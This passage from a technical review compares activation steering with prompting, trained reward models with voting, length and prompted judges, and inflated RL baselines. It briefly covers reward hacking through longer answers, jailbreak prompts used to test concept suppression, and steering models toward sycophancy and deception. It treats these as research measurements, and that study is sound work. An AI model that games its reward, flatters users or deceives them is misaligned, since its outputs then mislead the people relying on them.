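so tokens on which the feature is already active get a smaller push. Some researchers combine several features into one vector. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) does this in the expectation that a few well-chosen features will carry less unrelated information than a difference in means.

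### The AxBench results

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They steered each model at two layers, which made four tasks of 500 concepts each. The concepts came from lists of sparse autoencoder features, and many are topics or kinds of wording. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

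A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. For the prompt baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed that instruction before the user's request.

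| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (best steering method) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
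| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns its steering vector from example answers. It came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model but fell far behind on the larger model, where prompting improved and steering did not.

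Xenos and colleagues later scored unsteered answers on 50 AxBench concepts at 0.15 to 0.17. The comparison is rough because they used a different judge and mostly different models, but it suggests that steering with sparse autoencoders barely raised scores in the original test.

The harmonic mean penalizes strong steering because strength raises the concept rating at the expense of the others. Suppose mild steering gives every answer a 1 for the concept and a 2 for relevance and fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Stronger steering raises the concept rating to 2 but makes a third of the answers ignore the instruction. Those answers score 0 overall and the rest score 2, so the average falls to 1.33. An ordinary mean of the three ratings would have risen from 1.67 to 1.78.

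This seems a reasonable way to score a chat assistant, since an answer that ignores the question is useless even if it mentions baseball often. The tuning also favored steering, which was tried at 14 strengths, while each concept had only one prompt. A more serious limitation is that inserting a topic into an unrelated answer has little to do with honesty or harmlessness. The task also suits prompts very well.

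### Can sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines?

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench understated the performance of sparse autoencoders, and that these can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the automatic feature labels were poor, so they made new ones from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics. They matched features to tags by checking which features were active on posts with each tag. Then they discarded rare tags, along with features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the best 50 matches.

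They also held features at a fixed level instead of adding a constant amount, used sparser autoencoders, and chose the strength separately for each feature from 20 values. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept. Their way of choosing the strength was therefore new mainly in using more test answers for each choice.

With these changes, sparse autoencoders scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums. This large improvement supports the complaint about labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, they got roughly the original poor result.

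But prompting was also a baseline, and the paper says sparse autoencoders are "still not fully competitive with prompting". Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original AxBench concepts, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so LoRA might well have scored higher on the new ones too. The paper therefore shows that sparse autoencoders can steer a model, but its evidence that they match LoRA is weak.

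Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a fair point when studying how models represent concepts, but it does not help a developer choose between steering and prompting. They also call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in production.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured some of that damage. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects sparse autoencoder features automatically. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice knowledge questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic. On the 8-billion-parameter model, steering scored 3.34 out of 5 for style and prompting scored 2.98. But steering cut accuracy to 46%, compared with 66% for prompting, and coherence to 2.24 out of 5, compared with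 4.62. When the target style was "educational", accuracy fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

The prompts in this test were also weak. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they raised the style score by only 0.02 points over no instruction. A more forceful prompt might have matched the steered style, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that steering did harm, but not how much a good prompt could have changed the style.

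### Steering that imitates a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) first compared a model's activations at each token of the same answer, with and without the steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

Their method, PSR, learns a different strength for each token from the activation itself:

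$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; h \cdot v + b)\,w$$

Here $v$ and $b$ are learned numbers that determine where steering is applied, and $w$ is the steering vector. The strongest version applies this at every layer. One form of training makes the steered activations match the prompted ones, and the other makes good example answers more probable. The table compares both forms with prompting. The persona scores measure how strongly a trait appears when the answers are as coherent as prompted ones. IFEval tests whether answers obey format instructions that a script can check.

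| Test | Model | Prompting | PSR, matched activations | PSR, matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | Gemma 2B | 0.731 | 0.871 | 0.690 |
| AxBench (0–2) | Gemma 9B | 1.075 | 1.120 | 0.827 |
| Personas | Llama 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| Personas | Llama 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 82.3 |
| Personas | Qwen 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (%) | Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| IFEval (%) | Gemma 2B | 66.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 |
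| IFEval (%) | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| IFEval (%) | Gemma 9B | 85.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 |

The version trained to match activations beat prompting on AxBench and personas, but lost to it on IFEval with all four models. Part of that loss occurs because some instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and one fixed vector per type of instruction cannot convey it.

The AxBench lead is less certain than the persona result. The prompting scores are copied from the 2025 paper, so a method developed a year later is compared with prompts that nobody has tried to improve. On the 9B model the lead is only 0.045 points, and better-worded prompts could plausibly erase it.

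*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 23 methods, including PSR. It measured side effects on general knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks, relevance and fluency. On both Gemma models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect.

The table below shows some of their results for the 2B model. The first three columns show changes from the unsteered model on 0-to-2 scales. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement in English remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

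| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

PSR gained 0.36 points more than the written prompt in concept but lost 0.37 points more in relevance. Whether that is an improvement depends on the application, so higher AxBench scores alone are a poor reason to prefer PSR to prompting.

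The two prompt rows may be the most useful for judging other papers. A prompt written for the concept got more of it into the answer than the fixed template did, and reduced relevance only about a third as much. Researchers who compare steering only with a template can therefore make steering look considerably better than it is.

### Traits, emotions and famous people

Bas and Novak compared difference-in-means steering with role-playing prompts on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored about the same as prompting or slightly higher on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

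Their explanation is that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts. That fits the pattern, and it makes sense that adding one vector would be less effective at eliciting a scientist's biography than naming her in the prompt. But they steered at only one layer, so a better vector might have narrowed the gap.

Steering's small lead on personality also doesn't account for the quality of the answers. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with at least 78 and about 88 for prompted ones. These averages may include steering strengths well above the best one, and they do not isolate personality traits. Even so, a three-point lead is hard to count as a win for steering when the losses in quality are this large.

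Xenos and colleagues handled quality better in their tests of personality and emotion, where they counted only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. Their results for Gemma 9B were as follows.

| Test | No steering | Prompting | Contrastive covariance steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
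| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

On the other two models, prompting again did better on AxBench and steering did better on the other tests, although the personality scores on Qwen were almost equal (85.8 and 86.3). On Gemma, the steering method still beat prompting on all three non-AxBench tests with its two main settings fixed instead of tuned for each concept.

The prompt, however, was one short instruction, such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." On TruthfulQA, Gemma was less truthful and informative with this prompt than with no instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a good prompt could do. The emotion test gives higher scores for more intense emotion, up to 100 when the emotion dominates the text. The team chose the steering strength that scored highest but did not try prompts that asked for more intensity. These results are the strongest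 evidence in favour of steering for changing behaviour, but the experiments need to be rerun with tuned prompts before anyone concludes that steering is better.

### What can steering do that a prompt cannot?

Steering could be worth using even if it only matched prompting, provided it had some other advantage. The one researchers mention most is adjustable strength. A developer can set the strength to any number, whereas a prompt has to express degree in words. Yang and colleagues conclude that this keeps steering useful, because it can produce stronger effects than their prompts did. However, they varied the strength of the steering methods but ran each prompt at a single level. A fair test would include prompts asking for a hint of the concept, a moderate amount and as much as possible.

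Steering one behaviour also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours and three models. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the effects, so comparing vectors is a poor way to predict them.

A more distinctive benefit of steering is that users have a harder time overriding it, because a message can override an instruction but cannot change a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* with RePS, a method that trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without a concept. They suppressed the concept by removing the part of each activation that points along the vector. Suppression held up against jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction to avoid the concept. More steering papers should include this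 kind of test, because it directly measures something prompts do badly. A filter that checks finished answers would be another good baseline, since it is also harder for users to override than an instruction.

The effect of steering might also last longer in a conversation. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B and counted the answers that were both fluent and on the chosen concept. The share fell from 93% to 80% with steering and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. Each method had only 30 conversations, so the nine-point difference at the end could be due to chance. The steered text also became less fluent, while the prompted text did not. The team did not test repeating the instruction every few turns, which would be an easy fix for the prompt.

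A steering vector can also be used to detect a concept, by measuring how far an activation points in the vector's direction. Wu and colleagues evaluated each method by the probability that it rated a text with the concept above one without it. Difference in means scored 0.942, slightly above a prompted language model at 0.929. A simple classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which means much of the task was easy.

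Steering also saves the tokens that an instruction takes up, though these papers' main results do not measure the saving. It is probably small for a short prompt, and steering requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide.

Developers with access to a model's activations can combine steering with prompting. On IFEval, Heyman and Vandeputte used a single-layer version of PSR alongside the prompt and raised the share of instructions followed from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 9B, though coherence fell slightly on both. The gains are large enough to matter in practice, but the baseline was an ordinary prompt. Repeating the instruction in the prompt, or making a second call to check and fix the format, might have fixed some of the same failures.

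## What do reward models add beyond length, voting and a prompted judge?

Training a reward model takes thousands to millions of rated comparisons, and running one adds computation to every output it scores. A developer could instead favour longer answers, count votes among answers, or ask an existing language model which answer is best. Each has matched trained reward models in some tests, and voting has beaten many of them in mathematics. Trained reward models look most useful on open-ended tasks, where answers cannot be counted as votes, and in systems that need a very large number of scores with little computation per score.

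### Length as a rival

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human ratings from WebGPT, upvotes from Stack Exchange, and machine-made labels on conversations from RLCD. Training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230.

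The team grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Features other than length accounted for about 2% of the gain, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The share was 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer.

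Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. For an answer of length $\ell$ and a target length $L$, the reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

They also drew eight answers from the starting model and returned the longest. The table shows how often a panel of simulated judges preferred each method to the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

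| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each figure comes from 500 prompts, so the first two rows are effectively tied. Picking the longest of eight answers did badly on two of the three datasets, so the judges were not judging by length alone, and training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more description. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to between 51% and 58%.

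They also trained reward models on data balanced so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the other two datasets, it fell by seven or eight points but stayed well above chance. So the WebGPT reward model had learned little except length, while the others had learned more.

Evaluators have since started to correct for this. Since 2024, AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has reported a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the judge would have chosen had the answers been equally long. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input. This corrects the final evaluation, but a reward model used in training can still favour longer answers.

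Presentation seems to affect the scores of newer reward models less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks the better answer higher when the style varies. Their 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored 67.6, below a prompted GPT-4o at 73.1. A newer model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.6.

Guiding generation with a reward model can still make solutions longer. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) used a process reward model to choose each step of a small model's solutions to GSM8K problems. The solutions averaged 311 tokens, compared with 159 for the small model alone. The paper's own method reached almost the same accuracy (85.7% against 86.0%) with 173 tokens, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

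### Turning step scores into one score

Majority voting needs only the final answers, whereas selecting an answer with a process reward model requires a rule for combining the step scores, usually multiplying them, taking the lowest, or taking the last.

These rules can disagree. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has two steps that score 0.8 and 0.98. Multiplying the scores gives 0.60 for the long solution and 0.78 for the short one, so the short one ranks higher. Taking the lowest score ranks the long one higher, at 0.95 against 0.8.

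Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the training labels were made. (This is the team that develops the Qwen models, not the one that compared debate methods.) Human labels mark whether a step is correct, so multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and records whether it reaches the right answer. A reward model trained on those labels predicts eventual success, and its last score already takes the whole solution into account.

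The rule for combining a reward model's step scores can matter as much as the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 67.6% on seven tests when its step scores were multiplied together, and 66.1% when only the last step's score was used. Majority voting scored 66.2%, so using only the last score would have eliminated the reward model's advantage.

### Voting against process reward models

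Zhang and colleagues compared voting with their own two process reward models, nine others, and an outcome reward model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column covers a different set of tests, so its numbers cannot be compared with those in the other two columns.

| Selection method | 7B generator, 8 answers | 72B generator, 8 answers | 7B generator, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
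| Majority vote | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Nine other process reward models | 61.6–64.9 | 67.7–69.5 | 45.7–55.2 |
| New 7B process reward model | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| New 72B process reward model | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| 72B outcome reward model | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |

Voting beat the other nine process reward models in every column. Only the two 72-billion-parameter reward models always beat voting, and they used much more computation. If computation is proportional to model size, generating eight answers with a 7B model and scoring them with a 72B reward model takes about as much computation as generating 90 answers with the 7B model and voting. The table gives each method the same number of answers, so it does not account for this difference in computation.

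Choosing among answers with process reward models may consistently improve on a single answer, but it plainly doesn't consistently improve on a vote. Some papers give a rosier impression. For example, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that choosing this way "consistently improves final performance".

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, started from the puzzle that voting can beat a costly reward model. They concluded that developers should combine the two. Under simplifying assumptions, the best method is a vote in which an answer with reward score $p$ has the weight

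$$w = \log\frac{P(p \mid \text{correct})}{P(p \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the language model's chance of answering correctly, and $m$ is the number of different answers proposed. If the reward scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every answer has the same weight, as in an ordinary vote. If a low score is strong evidence of a mistake, the weight can be negative, so the solution counts against its own answer.

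In practice, a simpler weight did better than estimating all these quantities:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The threshold $b$ is chosen on questions with known answers. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and one gives 15, with a score of 0.8. An ordinary vote returns 12. A vote weighted by raw scores also returns 12, because its scores add up to 1.0 and the score for 15 is only 0.8. With $b = 0.5$, the weights for 12 add up to −2.1 and the weight for 15 is 1.4, so the calibrated vote returns 15.

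Kuang and colleagues tested this on MATH competition problems, with 32 answers per question. The table averages accuracy over five language models.

| Process reward model | Majority vote | Highest score | Vote weighted by raw score | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
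| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

(The vote should be the same in every row, since it ignores the reward model. The last row probably used different answers for two of the language models.)

On average, voting beat choosing the highest-scored answer for only one of these five reward models. These results are much better for reward models than Zhang and colleagues' results, even though the two studies share some reward models. The difference is probably due to the weaker generators here. Voting already solved 87% of MATH problems in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, compared with roughly 50% to 70% here. Voting helps less when the generator's most common answer is often wrong, which leaves more room for a reward model to improve on it.

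The calibrated vote came out ahead in every row, but unlike ordinary voting, it used 1,000 questions with known answers to set the threshold and needs a reward model to score every answer. If scoring an answer takes as much computation as writing one, the matched baseline is an ordinary vote over 64 answers, which could be noticeably stronger. In Chegini and Feizi's tests of a small Qwen model on MATH, going from 16 votes to 32 raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.0%. Kuang and colleagues' headline result is that calibration needs only 21% to 37% of the computation, but that is relative to the vote weighted by raw scores and counts only the number of answers.

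### Scoring steps or whole answers

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the 72B process reward model and the 72B outcome reward model were nearly tied when choosing among eight answers, and the outcome model was ahead when choosing among 64. Scoring each step therefore added little to the choice of a final answer, even in mathematics.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) is a more controlled comparison of four types of reward model, all trained from the same base models, across 14 subjects including law, health and history. Two types return a number directly, one for the whole answer and one for each step. The other two first write a critique, again of either the whole answer or each step, and the score is the probability they give to a final "yes".

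Among the models that returned a number directly, those that scored each step beat those that scored whole answers in mathematics, as earlier work had found, but the two types did about equally well across the 14 subjects. The model that critiqued whole answers was the most reliable overall, and the one that critiqued each step was not competitive.

Long solutions are one reason. If a reward model misjudges 3% of correct steps, it will approve every step of a correct ten-step solution 74% of the time, but of a forty-step solution only 30% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which a process reward model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that an outcome reward model's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, so it can't show that outcome models avoid this problem. In their data, the model that critiqued steps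 helped less in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the benefit of the model that scored steps directly had almost no correlation with length (−0.06).

Label quality could also explain some of the results. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, while a language model labelled them in the other subjects. Adding artificial errors to the mathematics labels made the model that scored steps directly perform much worse.

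A deeper disagreement is over how to judge solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. These made up 15% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Lee and colleagues fault process reward models for rejecting such solutions, since a language model can notice an error and recover from it. Zhang and colleagues consider accepting them a failure, because the reasoning is flawed. Both positions are reasonable. Only the result may matter for a homework answer, but a developer who wants reasoning that people can trust should care about the steps.

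Process reward models can find wrong steps in a solution, which voting cannot do. In solutions with right answers but wrong steps, Zhang and colleagues' two models located the error 54% and 58% of the time, compared with 4% to 38% for the other process reward models. A model's accuracy at choosing answers is a poor guide to how well it finds errors. A reward model trained on human step labels was slightly less accurate at choosing answers than one trained on a larger set of automatic labels (64.9% against 65.9%), but it scored higher on ProcessBench, which tests error-finding (56.5 against 40.1).

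Comparing methods at the same number of answers also leaves out the computation needed to write critiques. In the 14-subject tests, Lee and colleagues' critics wrote ten critiques of each answer, so choosing among 16 answers took 160 critiques.

### Asking an untrained model

A prompted judge needs no preference data, but its performance depends heavily on what it is asked to do. Zhang and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to mark each step of eight solutions, and chose the solution with the highest share of correct steps. This scored 65.3%, below voting. When the same model compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, it scored 67.6%, the same as their trained 7B reward model. Their 72B reward model scored 69.3%.

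The best prompted model was much better than the 72B process reward model at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the reward model 78.3 and GPT-4o 61.9. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, current prompted models would presumably beat the reward model by more.

Chegini and Feizi used an untrained model in another way, by measuring the probability it assigned to each piece of text. A small model writes several candidate chunks of, say, 20 tokens. For each chunk, the program subtracts the small model's average log-probability per token from the large model's, then keeps the chunk with the highest result. Equal chunk lengths matter because the large model gave longer steps higher scores even after averaging over tokens.

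The table below averages their results over five mathematics tests. The small models chose from 32 candidates in the first two columns and 16 in the third.

| Method | Llama 1B, guided by 70B | Qwen 1.5B, guided by 32B | Qwen 7B, guided by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one answer | 15.4 | 31.0 | 52.9 |
| Small model, majority vote | 23.9 | 41.5 | 60.1 |
| Trained 72B process reward model picks steps | 32.4 | 49.8 | 65.2 |
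| Untrained large model picks chunks | 37.7 | 52.9 | 63.7 |
| Large model answers alone | 54.8 | 58.4 | 64.1 |

The untrained scorer beat the trained reward model with the two smallest generators and lost by 1.5 points with the third. Two of the five tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so small differences mean little. The bottom row gives stronger evidence. In all three columns, the large model did better when it answered the questions itself than when it acted as a scorer. Answering also took less computation, because the scorer had to read 16 or 32 versions of every chunk. Scoring might still be faster, because a model can read text in parallel but has to write it sequentially. But a developer who can run the large model should try asking it directly first.

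Outside mathematics, careful prompting can greatly change how well a judge performs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which they choose the best response. Adding task-specific criteria to the prompt and averaging repeated scores raised accuracy by 13.5 points, to 85.8%, and the criteria cost almost nothing. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 64.9 on the same benchmark and their trained 8B model based on Qwen3 at 78.2, though the strongest model in their series, based on Llama 3.1, does better. The Qwen3 model has a clear lead over GPT-4o with a plain prompt, but a better prompt and a newer judge could remove it.

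Old judges are weak baselines too. The reward-model paper *RightDiff* (November 2026) uses three models from 2024 as its prompted judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Beating them is little evidence that the new reward model is better than a judge developers would use today.

If a judge's scores are used for training, the judge needs to avoid ties as well as be accurate. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If a judge gives every answer 4 out of 5, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often judges give tied rewards as well as how often they are right. Trained reward models rarely give ties because their scores are continuous.

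### New objectives, ensembles and fixes for reward hacking

Most reward models still use the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers have proposed many replacements, but Liu and colleagues found little benefit from them. Among reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, their own earlier model had the highest average over the newer benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a changed loss function. Its margin over one variant was tiny (71.2 against 71.0 on the seven benchmarks in their main table), and they caution that the result covers only this family of models. Still, it suggests that a new objective should be tested against a well-tuned Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data.

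Better data made a much bigger difference. Liu and colleagues trained a 0.6B model on 26 million selected preference pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry objective. It averaged 70.9, about the same as the earlier model 45 times its size, and their 8B Qwen3 model averaged 79.3. Prompted judges labelled some of the pairs after seeing similar examples labelled by people, so the trained models partly reproduce the judgments of the prompted judges they could replace, using less compute.

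Even if a reward model makes a real gain on a benchmark, the language model trained with it may not improve. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports four reward models that were well suited to the language model being trained and scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark. After reinforcement learning, the language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Other reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in reinforcement learning, because they were built from a different model or trained on different kinds of prompts.

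Ensembles average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. If each of $k$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the errors of reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by only 40%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preferences are also likely to share biases, such as a bias toward long answers, which averaging does not remove. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to run, so a fair baseline would be a single larger reward model or one trained on more data.

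The simplest remedy for reward hacking is to optimise less, by using a smaller n in best-of-n or a stronger drift penalty in reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues compared a stronger penalty with three other fixes for excessive length. The table shows win rates against ordinary reinforcement learning, so 50% means no loss of quality according to the simulated judges.

| Fix | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
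|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Stronger drift penalty | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% | 46% | 41% |
| Penalty for length | failed | failed | 44% |
| Long answers left out of training | 48% | failed | failed |

"Failed" means that training did not raise the reward. The special fixes did three or four points better than the stronger drift penalty on WebGPT, but elsewhere they were within two points of it or did not work at all. With 500 prompts per comparison, even the WebGPT lead could be partly due to chance. The judges may also have preferred long answers, which would make every fix look worse here than it was.

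### Open-ended tasks

A reward model can rank summaries and advice, for which voting doesn't work. Choosing the top-ranked answer improves quality enough for people to notice, as human ratings of WebGPT's best-of-64 answers showed.

Reward signals also work in training on such tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had people compare a trained model with its starting model without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%, with the rest tied. The raters were not experts and the test was small, but these limits are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result shows that the reward was useful, but not that it was better than another reward.

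The main advantage of a trained reward model over a prompted judge, the remaining baseline on these tasks, is its lower cost. On a benchmark of real human preferences, Liu and colleagues' 8B Qwen3 model agreed with people 70.6% of the time and GPT-4o 67.7%. Their 1.7B version practically matched GPT-4o at 67.6%, which is a large saving for a developer who has to score millions of outputs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which deals with comparing websites, describes the same trade-off between a prompted model, which gives immediate access to the best available abilities, and a reward model, which can be more accurate and cheaper to run if it has enough data from the task. A developer with few ratings, or only a few hundred outputs to compare, would probably do better to work on the judge's prompt.

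## How much of a training gain remains when the starting model is measured properly?

A training method's gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score. If a bad prompt, an unsuitable temperature or a faulty answer parser lowers the starting score, the gain looks larger even though the trained model is no better.

In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 problems. The parser, a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, reads only what is inside a box. The model writes 15 of its correct answers outside the box, so it scores 45. After training, it always uses the box and solves three more problems, so it scores 63. A paper would report a gain of 18 points, but a better parser would have produced 15 of them without training.

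Most published re-measurements are in mathematics, where a program checks each answer and training needs no reward model. In these re-measurements, several well-known gains shrank by about half and others disappeared. Training with correct rewards still helped most models that had not already learned to reason at length.

### Low starting scores in seven papers

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with figures from the models' developers and from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models in one standard set-up. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than these sources, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the properly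 measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues blame prompts, temperatures, token limits and answer parsing, all of which researchers can fix without training.

Several of the seven papers used Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models from Alibaba with extra training in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained on a single problem. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, compared correct rewards with much worse ones. One version rewarded the model's own most common answer, another rewarded selected wrong answers, another flipped a coin, and another rewarded any answer written in a box. The table shows scores on MATH-500. Those for one-problem training come from a digest of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*

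| Training | Reported start | Re-measured start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over re-measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Correct answers, 7B model | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answers, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong answers, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random rewards, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
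| Any answer in a box, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
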